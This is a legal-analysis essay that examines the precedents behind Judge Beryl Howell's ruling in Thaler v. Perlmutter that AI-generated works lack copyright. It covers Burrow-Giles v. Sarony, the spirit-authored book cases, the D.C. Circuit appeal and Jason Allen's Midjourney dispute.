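# The precedents behind Judge Beryl Howell's ruling on AI authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter

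## Howell's ruling and the Copyright Office rule it upheld

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that U.S. copyright law does not protect an image that an artificial intelligence (AI) system generated without human involvement. The plaintiff, Stephen Thaler, is a computer scientist who builds such systems. The defendant, Shira Perlmutter, was Register of Copyrights, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, which had refused to register the image. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit reached the same result on different grounds in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Howell drew on older decisions about a photograph, books attributed to spirits, a garden, and a monkey's pictures of itself. The judges in those cases were not considering generative AI, so how far those decisions apply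 to it depends on what each court had to decide.

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights in a work, including the rights to copy it and to make new works based on it. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, which is still in force, these rights arise automatically once an author fixes an original work in a lasting form, and they normally last until 70 years after the author's death. Registration is a separate step in which a claimant asks the Copyright Office to record the claim, and the Office checks whether copyright covers that kind of material. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, the government's Supreme Court filing by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, explains that the owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Office has registered the work or refused to, and that the certificate can serve as initial evidence that the copyright is valid. Howell reasoned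 that if the Office correctly refuses registration because the material is not copyrightable, no copyright ever existed.

A work must also be original. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices* (1984), an edition of the manual that guides the Office's staff, explains that an original work comes from its author and is not a copy of something else. It must contain some minimum of creative expression, but it need not be new to the world or have artistic merit. Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the picture would plainly have qualified if Thaler had made it himself without a computer. The Office refused to register it on a different ground, that it lacked the kind of author copyright requires.

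A court's holding is the point it had to decide to reach its result, and lower courts must follow it. A dictum is a statement the result did not depend on, which later judges may find persuasive but need not follow. Howell sat in a federal trial court in Washington. Of the decisions she cited on authorship, only the Supreme Court's could bind her, because the others came from trial courts and from appeal courts in other parts of the country.

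### What Thaler told the Office

Thaler applied to register the picture, titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", on 3 November 2018, according to the Office's final decision as reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*. The D.C. Circuit gives the date as 19 May 2019. He named his own AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the author and described the picture as "[c]reated autonomously by machine". He listed himself only as the claimant and gave "Ownership of the machine" as the basis of the transfer. He added in a note that he wanted to register the picture as a work made for hire. Under that doctrine, an employer counts as the author of what an employee makes on the job, and Thaler proposed that he be treated as his software's employer.

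The Office refused to register the picture on 12 August 2019 for lack of a human author. Thaler asked it twice to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but argued that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no support in statute or case law. The Review Board, the Office's last level of appeal, turned him down on 14 February 2022.

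He then sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions in court. The judge in such a case decides whether the agency acted lawfully and explained itself, without holding a trial or finding facts. She normally relies on the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The agency may defend its decision only with the reasons it gave at the time, and the challenger may not introduce facts that the agency never had a chance to weigh.

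In court, Thaler changed his account. He wrote that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work" and that the system operated only at his direction. Howell found that these statements contradicted what he had told the Copyright Office and never tried to correct, and that they came too late.

Thaler's side disputes her reading of the record. Abbott, in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, pointed out that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional" authorship and had told the Office that he was the system's user and programmer. Abbott is also right that the harsher phrase the government attributed to Thaler, that the image involved no "creative contribution from a human actor", was the Review Board's. But programming a system differs from deciding what a particular picture will look like, and Howell found no evidence in the record that Thaler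 had made any such decision. On appeal, Thaler gave the point one sentence in his opening brief, and the D.C. Circuit treated it as abandoned.

The case before Howell was unusually simple because the applicant himself said that a machine had generated the work autonomously. Her holding covers works of that kind. She expressly set aside the question of whether someone who writes detailed prompts (the instructions a user gives an AI system) can be the author of the output.

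### Howell's reasons

Howell began by conceding that copyright has long adapted to new technology and that Congress wrote that flexibility into the 1976 Act, which covers works in any medium "now known or later developed". But in her view, there had always been a human being's creativity behind the tool. She took this from *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, the 1884 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph. She described the photographer there as having "ultimate creative control" over how the work would look.

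Howell then turned to the text of the Copyright Act, which protects "original works of authorship" but doesn't define "author". She consulted dictionaries and concluded that an author is an originator "with the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor". This definition does not clearly exclude machines, because people can disagree about what machines have the capacity to do. Howell seems to have recognized this, because she went on to ask whether the originator must be human and relied on history to conclude that it must.

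The Constitution empowers Congress to promote "science and useful arts" by giving authors and inventors exclusive rights for a limited time. Howell read the clause as a bargain with people, in which the public gets more books and pictures because individuals have a reason to make them. James Madison had defended the power in the same terms, saying that the public good coincides with "the claims of individuals". Machines don't need that encouragement, but Thaler wanted the copyright for himself, and Abbott argues that refusing it discourages people from building and using creative systems. The D.C. Circuit later answered that people can still get copyright in what they make with AI's assistance. That is a fair answer for most users, but it doesn't address the case of someone whose system really does work alone.

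Her next argument is weak. The Copyright Act of 1909, which preceded the present statute, allowed a "person" to secure copyright "for his work", and Howell concluded that the old law was "unambiguously limited to the works of human creators". But a corporation is also a person in law, and Abbott notes that corporations have been authors "without controversy for over a century". The U.S. Copyright Office accepted corporate authors under the 1909 Act. Its *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices* (1967) gives, as an example of a mistake, an application that names Jules Meredith as author instead of the publishing company that employed Meredith. Howell could reply that a human employee did the creative work behind each corporate author. That may be true, but her argument would then depend on the employee's role and not on the word "person".

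The House report on the 1976 Act gave her stronger support. According to the report, Congress meant to carry over the existing standard of original authorship "without change". If judges and officials before 1976 understood authors to be human, Congress kept that understanding in the new Act.

Howell again cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Burrow-Giles*, and added *Mazer v. Stein* (1954) and *Goldstein v. California* (1973), both of which define authorship in terms of a creator and that creator's ideas. She also cited five lower-court decisions. *Urantia*, *Penguin Books* and *Oliver* concerned texts that people ascribed to spirits or a divine voice, *Kelley* concerned a garden, and *Naruto* concerned a macaque's photographs. She presented these five decisions as consistently refusing to recognise copyright where no human was involved, though she acknowledged that *Naruto* was decided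 on statutory standing, which is whether a statute gives a particular plaintiff the right to sue. She observed that Thaler could cite no case to the contrary.

Thaler also claimed ownership under property law and the work-for-hire doctrine. Howell reasoned that these can determine who holds a copyright but cannot create one, so she did not need to analyze them. She added in a footnote that the work-for-hire doctrine would not have helped Thaler anyway, because the statute refers to "his or her employment" or else requires a signed agreement, and software can neither be an employee nor sign an agreement.

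### The practice under review

Howell upheld the human authorship requirement, which allows copyright only in works with a human author. The Copyright Office had been working towards this rule for decades. In an annual report published in 1966, the Register told Congress that computers were raising difficult questions of authorship. The Register wrote that the "crucial question" appeared to be whether a work was basically human, with the computer as "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". Abbott dismisses this as the "musings" of a former Register. The Register's statement was tentative, but it drew the distinction that the Office still uses.

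According to the D.C. Circuit, the Office formally adopted the requirement in 1973, when the first edition of its Compendium stated that works must "owe their origin to a human agent". The manual already existed in 1967, but its part on works of art, where the 1973 wording appears, was still marked "to be prepared". The art chapter of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium II* (1984) uses nearly the same sentence in an example about a novelty item made of two plastic sheets with coloured liquid petroleum between them, which forms a new pattern at every touch. The maker cannot claim the patterns because they "do not owe their origin to a human agent". If the 1973 sentence was part of the same example, as seems likely, then part of what the court took for a general rule began as advice to examiners about one novelty item.

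In its 1984 manual, under the heading "Human author", the U.S. Copyright Office stated as a general rule that a copyrightable work "must owe its origin to a human being". It excluded material produced solely by nature, plants or animals. The art chapter adds two examples of what the rule excluded. The first is linoleum flooring with a pebble design that a mechanical process produced in random, unrepeatable patterns. The second is a piece of driftwood, which was excluded "even if polished and mounted" because its form came from the sea.

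The third edition of the Compendium, which the Office issued in 2014 and has since revised, keeps the rule in sections 306 and 313.2. Under section 306, the Office refuses any claim where it finds that no human being created the work. Section 313.2 gives examples of what is excluded, including works produced by nature, animals or plants, and those produced by a machine or mechanical process that runs "randomly or automatically without any creative input or intervention from a human author". Thaler's description of his picture matched that wording almost exactly. The Office issued guidance on AI in 2023, after it had refused his claim under this more general text.

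Such a manual carries little legal weight by itself. The preface to the 1984 edition describes it as a guide for staff and "not a book of rules", and IPMall's *Compendium I & II*, a page in an online library of intellectual property materials, explains that internal manuals, unlike regulations, lack the force of law. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless referred to the Compendium's contents as regulations. Sauer and colleagues used the more careful word "guidance", and Abbott treated that as a concession that the human authorship requirement had no legal source.

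The complaint does little to weaken Howell's ruling. She mentioned the Compendium only when recounting the refusals, in which the Office had cited section 306. She was reviewing the Office's practice, and she upheld it based on the statutory text, the history and the cases. She also did not defer to the Office on what "author" means, so her approach is consistent with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts must reach their own judgment on the meaning of statutes.

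### The appeal

The D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025, in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett. She, too, started from the 1976 Act's lack of a definition of "author", but she looked to the Act's other provisions for the meaning. Copyright belongs to the author from the start, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights. A transfer needs the owner's signature, an unpublished work has protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines don't have lives in this sense, or families, domiciles or intentions, and Congress treated them as tools where it mentioned them in the Act.

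None of these provisions sets a requirement that every author must meet. Millett gave the example of married women in the nineteenth century, who wrote copyrighted books when the law forbade them to own the copyrights. She argued that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. This argument is stronger than Howell's from the 1909 Act because it does not depend on a single word.

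Millett's second ground was that Congress had adopted the Office's reading. Courts infer that Congress keeps a term's settled meaning when it enacts the term again, and Millett thought the meaning of "author" was settled by 1976. She cited the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which Congress had set up in 1974 to study copyright and computers. In its final report, CONTU saw "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes authorship to a work. It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to do.

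The evidence for a settled meaning is weaker than the court suggested. It consists of a tentative passage in an annual report, a staff manual three years older than the Act, and CONTU's 1978 report, which came two years after Congress had voted. Millett addressed the report's timing by pointing to CONTU's earlier meetings, at which no member had suggested that computers were authors, and to a 1980 amendment that left the authorship provisions unchanged. Relying on CONTU against Thaler is also awkward, because if a computer does only what someone directs it to do, then a person is behind every output, which is close to the argument he had forfeited.

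The D.C. Circuit decided the case under the Copyright Act, so it did not rule on the Office's argument that the Constitution itself requires a human author. It therefore left open whether Congress could extend copyright to machine-made works.

Millett relied on the older cases much less than Howell had. She cited the lower-court decisions in a few lines, as evidence that Congress had left a known rule in place. She said *Kelley* had "squarely held" that authors must be human, while *Urantia* and *Naruto* had only "strongly implied" it. She did not use *Penguin Books* or *Oliver*, and she cited *Burrow-Giles* as an example of copyright's growth to cover new technology. She also remarked that the author of an AI-assisted work could be the person "who created, operated, or used" the system. The result did not depend on that remark, so it is a dictum, and she described disputes about how much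 a human must contribute as "neither here nor there".

### Thaler's replies and the Supreme Court

Abbott answered the textual argument by citing other provisions of the Act, including its definition of an "anonymous work", which he quoted as a work "of which no natural person is identified as author". Crouch asks in *“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight* why the Act would define such a category if every author must be a natural person. But Abbott's quotation leaves out the phrase "on the copies or phonorecords", which comes just before the words he used. The definition therefore depends on whom the copies name, so a novel with no name on its title page is anonymous even though somebody wrote it.

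He also cited a provision that is harder to dismiss. Under the Act, whether something counts as a "United States work" depends in some cases on whether all its authors are "legal entities" with headquarters in the country. Millett had written that Congress took care not to use "author" by itself for anything non-human, but it appears to have done so here. Her opinion does not discuss the definition. This weakens her argument only to a limited extent, since an entity with a headquarters is a company or a government body, and nobody disputes that these can hold the status of author when a person has created the work for them.

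In works made for hire, the employer "is considered the author". Abbott reads this as plain recognition of non-human authors. Millett stresses the word "considered", which she takes to mean that a human being creates the work and the law at once passes the author's status to the employer. Her reading explains why a company can be an author without implying that a machine can, because the company's claim still begins with someone's creative labour. Abbott's best point is against the claim that Congress had adopted the Office's view. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989) the Supreme Court refused to read case law under the 1909 Act into the word "employee" in the 1976 Act, reasoning that the silence of Congress is ordinarily just silence. The same reasoning could apply to "author", but Millett's argument from the other provisions would stand even if it did.

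On 9 October 2025, Thaler asked the Supreme Court for a writ of certiorari, an order agreeing to review a case. SCOTUSblog's docket for *Thaler v. Perlmutter* shows that the government waived its right to respond and that the Court then requested a response, a sign of at least some interest. The Court denied the petition on 2 March 2026. The denial did not decide the merits. It left the D.C. Circuit's decision in force, so that court's holding binds the federal trial court in Washington and is persuasive authority everywhere else. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, noted that the denial came without comment but incorrectly wrote that the Court had "agreed" with the government and the D.C. Circuit.

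## Photography and authorship in Burrow-Giles v. Sarony

Of the three Supreme Court decisions that Howell cited on authorship, *Burrow-Giles* is the only one in which the justices had to decide whether someone who worked with a machine was an author. Around January 1882, Napoleon Sarony, who ran a large photography business in New York, made a portrait of Oscar Wilde under an agreement with him. A lithographic company copied the portrait, titled "Oscar Wilde, No. 18", and Sarony sued. The trial court awarded him $600 for the plates and for 85,000 copies the company had sold or offered for sale, plus $10 for copies it still held, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884).

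Congress had already listed photographs among the works that could be copyrighted, so the company could not win on the wording of the statute. Instead, it challenged the statute's constitutionality. The Constitution empowers Congress to protect the "writings" of "authors". The company argued that a photograph merely reproduces on paper the exact features of a person or thing, so it is not a writing and its maker is not an author.

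Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the Court, began with the copyright acts of 1790, which covered maps and charts as well as books, and 1802, which added engravings and etchings. Many of the people behind those acts had helped write the Constitution, and Miller thought their practice "almost conclusive" evidence that its word "writings" meant more than books. He reasoned that the 1802 act probably left out photographs only because photography did not yet exist. He used a dictionary's definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin; originator; maker", and defined writings as all the forms in which "the ideas in the mind of the author are given visible expression". Congress could therefore allow copyright in photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author".

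The company had also argued that any originality in photography lay in inventing the chemicals and apparatus, which patents could reward, and that the rest of the process was "merely mechanical". Miller wrote that this "may be true" of "the ordinary production of a photograph", in which case copyright would give no protection, but he added: "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing."

Miller based his decision on what Sarony had proved. Officials examined patent applications for novelty, but at the time anyone could secure a copyright by depositing two copies with the Librarian of Congress, so an author who sued had to prove originality and "intellectual production" in court. The trial court had found that Sarony made the picture "entirely from his own original mental conception" by posing Wilde, choosing and arranging the costume and draperies, arranging the light and shade, and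 "suggesting and evoking the desired expression". On those findings, Miller held that the photograph was an original work of art and Sarony was its author.

Miller drew support from *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English decision of the previous year. The owners of a London photography business had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team and then registered themselves as the authors. They lost because the judges held that the employee was the author. One of the judges, Brett, looked for "the man who is the effective cause" of the picture. This reasoning counts against Thaler's claim, which he had told the Copyright Office rested on owning the machine. American law now treats many employers as authors, but it does so because Congress wrote a special rule for them.

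### Howell's use of the case

Writing for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Howell reasoned that a camera may only reproduce a scene mechanically, but does so after the photographer has formed a "mental conception" and given it form through decisions about pose, costume and light. This fairly describes the findings about Sarony. Howell also wrote that "ultimate creative control" over the work was "key" to the Supreme Court's conclusion. Miller did not mention control, and she cited no source for the phrase, although the Copyright Office had used it in its guidance on AI five months earlier.

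Control is a stricter test of authorship than origin. Miller credited Sarony with "suggesting and evoking" Wilde's expression, yet only Wilde could control his own face. A photographer can originate a portrait even though some of what makes it good comes from the sitter.

Miller held that a picture with a person's conception behind it qualifies for copyright. Howell needed the converse, that a picture without one does not qualify, and Miller had expressly declined to decide that about ordinary photographs. Still, his insistence on proof favors her conclusion, because an applicant who tells the Copyright Office that a machine made the picture autonomously has disclaimed the human conception that Sarony proved to win his case.

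Miller plainly assumed that an author must be human. He described copyright as a man's exclusive right to what "his own genius or intellect" produces. But he was choosing only between Sarony and no author at all, and nobody had argued that the camera was the author.

### The lamp bases and the pirated records

Howell's other two Supreme Court cases are less relevant. *Mazer v. Stein* (1954) concerned china statuettes of dancing men and women, which a firm of lamp makers had copyrighted as "works of art" and used as bases for table lamps. The Court noted that lamps made up nearly all of the firm's sales, but held that this commercial use did not invalidate the statuettes' copyright. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Mazer v. Stein*, it also made no difference that the lamps might qualify for a patent. Howell quoted a remark from the case that a work must be original,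 meaning "the author's tangible expression of his ideas". One of the lamp makers had created the original statuettes, so the Court had no reason to consider whether a non-human can have ideas.

In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), California prosecuted the defendants under a state record piracy law for copying commercial music recordings without permission. They argued that the law conflicted with the Constitution's Copyright Clause and with federal statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them because the Clause does not reserve all power to grant copyright to the federal government. The identity of the author was not at issue in this case either.

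Howell quoted from *Goldstein* the definition of an author as an "originator", which the justices had taken from *Burrow-Giles*. *Appellant’s Opening Brief* (Abbott and Lamoureux, 2024), filed for Thaler in the D.C. Circuit, quotes the whole sentence, and the part Howell left out does not help her ruling. In that sentence, the Court allowed that an author "may be viewed as an individual who writes an original composition", but then gave "originator" as the constitutional meaning. The justices thus widened the definition, but they did so to include more kinds of creative work, and it would be a stretch to read the sentence as opening authorship to machines.

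None of the three cases held that an author must be human. Each assumed it, and the assumption made no difference to the result. Howell's statement that the Supreme Court has "consistently recognized" the human authorship requirement is accurate only in the sense that the justices always had people in mind when they explained what authors do. The Court has never ruled on the requirement.

### Two readings of the precedent

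Thaler's lawyers, Abbott and Lamoureux, used *Burrow-Giles* as a guide to reading copyright law when technology changes. They argued that a photograph was not literally anyone's writing, but the Court protected it because it was the sort of thing copyright exists to protect. Since a mechanical process did not prevent copyright in 1884, they argued, it should not do so now. They dismissed the passages about the author's mind as "Gilded Age dicta".

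Abbott and Lamoureux also cited *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a case about a telephone directory that established the present test of originality. They said that Thaler's picture easily met this low standard because it was not a copy and combined its visual elements in a new way. Thaler also relies on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), a dispute over the decoration of cheerleading uniforms, in which the Court considered how people perceive a design, not how or why the designer made it.

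Neither *Feist* nor *Star Athletica* shows that a machine can be an author, as Thaler's argument requires. Courts use the *Feist* test to decide whether an author was creative enough, which presupposes that there is an author. *Star Athletica* was about separating the artistic features of a useful object from the object itself, and nobody doubted that people had designed the uniforms.

*Burrow-Giles* is also a poor example of judges stretching a statute to fit a new technology, because Congress had already legislated to protect photographs. The House report on the 1976 Act, which Abbott and Lamoureux themselves quoted, places photographs among the new forms of expression that needed legislation, rather than those that existing law already covered. The precedent would help Thaler more if Congress had passed a law protecting machine-made works and someone were challenging it. Even then, he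 would have to overcome Miller's words about "original intellectual conceptions".

The government relies on those words. The Office quoted them when it refused Thaler's application for the second time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a separate case, makes the argument at greater length. It argues that the Court accepted that photographs in general could have copyright, then examined whether this one was a "mere mechanical reproduction", and that Sarony won because he had decided how the picture would look. The government cited *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), in which Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, similarly read *Burrow-Giles* to mean that a photograph has copyright to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about things like pose, background and lighting.

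The government's reading is closer to the opinion. If the use of a machine had settled the matter in Sarony's favour, Miller would not have needed the findings about draperies and light, or had any reason to leave the status of ordinary photographs undecided. But this reading protects people who make creative decisions through a machine, as many AI users say they do.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Thaler listed his AI system as the author, which was in effect like naming the camera as the author of a photograph. The artist Jason Allen named himself, so his case is a better test of the analogy between AI and a camera. In 2022 he used Midjourney, a system that generates images from text, to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He applied to register the image that September without mentioning AI, and the Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he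 had used Midjourney.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's account of the record, Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four possible images. He used a feature that produces four variations on a chosen image, picked one result as "acceptable", retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He refused to disclose the prompts, saying this could be like "explaining a magic trick", and gave only the topics they covered, such as subject, tone, colours, composition and style. The Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused the application.

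The Copyright Office relied on guidance it had issued in March 2023, which compares prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". The user identifies what to depict, and the machine determines how. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line. After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It does register people's own contributions to works that include AI-generated material, and by January 2026 it had granted thousands of registrations for works made using AI.

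Allen sued in September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists an April 2025 report that he had hired Thaler's lawyer. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises his motion for judgment, which relies on *Burrow-Giles* and *Feist*. Allen says that he, like Sarony, had a specific picture in mind and made creative choices until a machine produced it. He accuses the Copyright Office of trying to "police a creator's methods".

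*Feist* is a risky authority for Allen. The Court in that case refused to reward hard work alone, so his 624 prompts prove little by themselves. The government used the number against him, arguing that someone who must try hundreds of times before getting an acceptable image is not determining what the image looks like. Allen's point about the prize also does not answer the Office's objection, because the Office said that most of the creativity was not his, not that the picture lacked creativity.

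Allen cited an article by the legal scholar Christine Haight Farley, who wrote that Sarony had assistants to stage the scene and work the camera. The government replied that this is irrelevant because the Court did not consider it. That is correct as to precedent, since Miller accepted the finding that Sarony had made the arrangement "entirely" himself. But the law does let people be authors of work that others carry out for them. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who had a printer combine several maps could be the author of the result, because he had directed the work "in specific detail" and the printer only transcribed it. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), by contrast, a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program. Allen has to show that his role was closer to the one in *Andrien*, and he has withheld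 the best evidence for that, his prompts.

### Snapshots and repeated prompts

Allen told the court that he deserves copyright just as people who use cameras and cellphones do. The cellphone comparison is harder for the Office to answer, because someone who points a phone at a street and presses the button has not arranged the light or the people, and software sets the focus and exposure. Miller left undecided whether copyright protects this "ordinary production of a photograph," but in practice people now have copyright in such pictures. Allen argues that if the Office demanded the same control from them as it demands from him, many existing registrations would be invalid.

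The government answers in part that the copyright in a photograph does not extend to everything in it. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The appeals court held that his copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church. The copyright in a snapshot may therefore cover only a few choices, such as the framing, whereas Allen sought copyright in the whole image.

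The government's main answer is that a single prompt can lead to very different pictures. "Celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A request for a white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears and one with an ear missing. Midjourney warned users in its instructions that "anything you leave out will be randomized". The U.S. Copyright Office argues that if the expression changes this much while the prompt stays the same, the prompt cannot be its source.

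This is persuasive as evidence, but how much of the picture a person's decisions settle is a better test than how much the output varies. A photographer who takes ten pictures of a breaking wave from one spot gets ten different waves and has copyright in all of them. If an engineer removed the randomness from an image generator, each prompt would always give the same picture, but the user would have decided no more of it than before. A snapshot photographer makes only a few decisions, but where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the shutter fix the view of a scene that already exists. A short prompt leaves nearly all of the picture undecided.

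Allen also argues that artists may adopt accidents as their own. He relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), in which the court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could claim the resulting variation. The government calls this dictum and points out that the slip is still the engraver's own. Allen conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner, and picking one image from a grid seems similar.

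But his use of variations went beyond picking images. The government asserts that at each stage he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, but its own account of the facts includes a feature that generated new images similar in style and composition to one he had chosen, so he could loosely steer the results. The government also set aside newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who tells such a system to move a figure to the left and dim the lamp behind it makes the kind of decision Sarony made, and the evidence about owl pitchers has little bearing on that person's claim.

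The case is before Judge William Martínez in the federal trial court in Colorado. Allen filed his motion on 25 August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the government answered on 16 January 2026 with a request for judgment in its favour. Law360 listed no ruling as of June 2026, and none appears to have followed. The decision may be narrow. The government asks the judge to defer to the Copyright Office's view of the facts, and because Allen's prompts are not in the administrative record, the judge could uphold the refusal without deciding whether a sufficiently detailed prompt can make its writer an author.

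## Books credited to spirits in Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra

Allen wants copyright in a whole image. Someone who uses an AI system can also make a smaller claim, that selecting and arranging material can give them copyright in the compilation even if the material itself is unprotected. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this doctrine to a book whose words both sides attributed to celestial beings.

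The Urantia Book began with a Chicago doctor, William Sadler, and a patient who seemed to pass on messages from spirits. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1995), Sadler studied the patient for more than eighteen years, and the patient handwrote at least some of the text. Sadler and a few followers formed the Contact Commission to work on the messages, while a larger circle read drafts and submitted questions. By about the mid-1930s they had 196 papers, supposedly from beings with titles such as the Chief of the Archangels of Nebadon. Members of the Commission later set up the Urantia Foundation, which published the papers as a book in 1955 and registered the copyright, naming itself as sole author.

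Kristen Maaherra had been reading the book since 1969. In 1990 she put its entire text on computer disks as a study aid and gave them away. The Foundation sued. Maaherra admitted the copying but argued that the Foundation had no valid copyright, because it had described the book wrongly when it renewed the registration in 1983, and because a book by celestial beings lacked human creativity and so was not a "work of authorship".

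### How the Ninth Circuit found a human author

Judge Mary Schroeder's opinion, which Northwest Urantia Association's *Copyright Appeals Results* (1997) reprints in abridged form, starts by conceding to the Foundation that copyright law does not expressly require "human" authorship, and notes that computer-generated works had caused considerable controversy. But she agreed with Maaherra that Congress had not meant to protect the creations of divine beings, and that for this book to have copyright, "some element of human creativity must have occurred."

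She then declined to decide where the revelations came from, treating the parties' belief in a celestial source as a matter of faith. The legal question was whether the first human beings to compile, select and arrange the teachings had produced something original as a whole, and she found that they had. The members of the Contact Commission might have had celestial guidance, but they "chose and formulated the specific questions asked", and those questions helped to determine the structure of each paper and the order of the papers. This met the requirement of originality, which calls for very little creativity.

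The copyright Schroeder recognised was narrow. Maaherra had copied the whole book, including the arrangement, but Schroeder wrote that a single revelation used outside the book would be like a "fact", which nobody can own. *September 1, 1997 Maaherra Motion* (Maaherra, 1997), filed after Maaherra lost, draws a comparison with modern Bibles, whose publishers have copyright in their maps, footnotes and cross-references although anyone may copy the scripture.

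The finding about the questions is open to doubt. In the law journal note *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, Rhee (1998) pointed out that the Foundation had admitted in the trial court that the Commission "lacked any power to control the production" of the papers. The Foundation said the celestial "personalities" had decided which questions to consider and what to include. The trial judge had also found that the questions responded to papers that already existed. Rhee thought the appeals court should have examined more closely what the humans contributed.

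Schroeder's approach is easier to defend if one takes seriously her refusal to rule on celestial beings. A judge who cannot find that an archangel wrote a paper or chose a question can credit the choice of questions only to the people who asked them. But the same logic would make the patient who wrote out the text its author, and Schroeder did not draw that conclusion.

### A Course in Miracles and Phylos the Thibetan

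*Penguin Books v. New Christian Church of Full Endeavor* concerned *A Course in Miracles*, which Helen Schucman, a psychologist at Columbia's medical centre in New York, began writing down in 1965. She heard a "Voice" that she later identified as Jesus. Sweet (2003) recounts that she filled nearly thirty notebooks over seven years and read them aloud to a colleague, William Thetford, who typed them. She then spent 13 or 14 months revising the grammar, paragraphs and headings with another psychologist, Kenneth Wapnick.

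Penguin, which was licensed to publish the book, sued a church that taught from it and wanted it freely available. The church argued that Christ was the author. In July 2000, Judge Robert Sweet dismissed that defence and granted a partial preliminary injunction, an order against copying while the case continued. Howell summarised his ruling as finding that Schucman and her two collaborators had contributed enough creativity to support human authorship.

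Howell did not mention that the copyright later failed. After a trial in 2003, Sweet found that Schucman's circle had distributed the manuscript before publishing it with a copyright notice in October 1975. Two witnesses estimated that hundreds of copies were handed out that summer. Under the law at the time, general distribution of a work without a notice could forfeit the copyright. The final judgment came in April 2004, and according to Circle of Atonement's *And Now It Belongs to the World*, the owner let the time for an appeal run out. The owner kept the copyright in the second edition, but it mostly covered the numbering system, since nearly all the words were already in the first. The loss had nothing to do with who wrote the book, so it does not undermine Sweet's ruling on authorship.

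The oldest of the three cases, *Oliver v. Saint Germain Foundation*, concerned *A Dweller on Two Planets*, a book that Frederick Spencer Oliver said he had taken down from a spirit called Phylos the Thibetan. The plaintiffs, who traded as Borden Publishing Company, accused a religious foundation of plagiarising the book (Dawkins, 1941), but they lost. Howell explained that the defendants had used the same kind of spirit messages but that nobody had accused them of copying Oliver's "style or arrangement".

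Her summary leaves out one of the judge's reasons, which had little to do with spirits. Oliver's book presented its contents as true, and the judge would not let its owners treat them as invented in order to sue. Anyone may use facts, so the defendants could use these. The rule can be harsh, because fake facts can be as original as fiction, as Smith's *Truth, Lies, and Copyright* points out. But it would apply equally to a memoir by an author who claimed no supernatural help.

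### Did courts "uniformly" decline copyright?

Howell wrote that courts had "uniformly declined" to grant copyright where no human took part in making the work, including where the supposed author was divine. None of these three cases is an example. The judges in *Urantia* and *Penguin* rejected the argument that a divine source prevented copyright, and the court decided *Oliver* on the basis of what the defendants had taken. A person also put the words of each book on paper, so all three involved considerable human work unless one believes that the spirits wrote them.

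Howell could draw from the cases only the condition that Schroeder set, and strictly, even that is a dictum. The Ninth Circuit had to decide that the Contact Commission had done enough, but the Foundation would also have won if the court had thought human creativity unnecessary. The D.C. Circuit's statement that *Urantia* only "strongly implied" the human authorship requirement is therefore more accurate than Howell's description.

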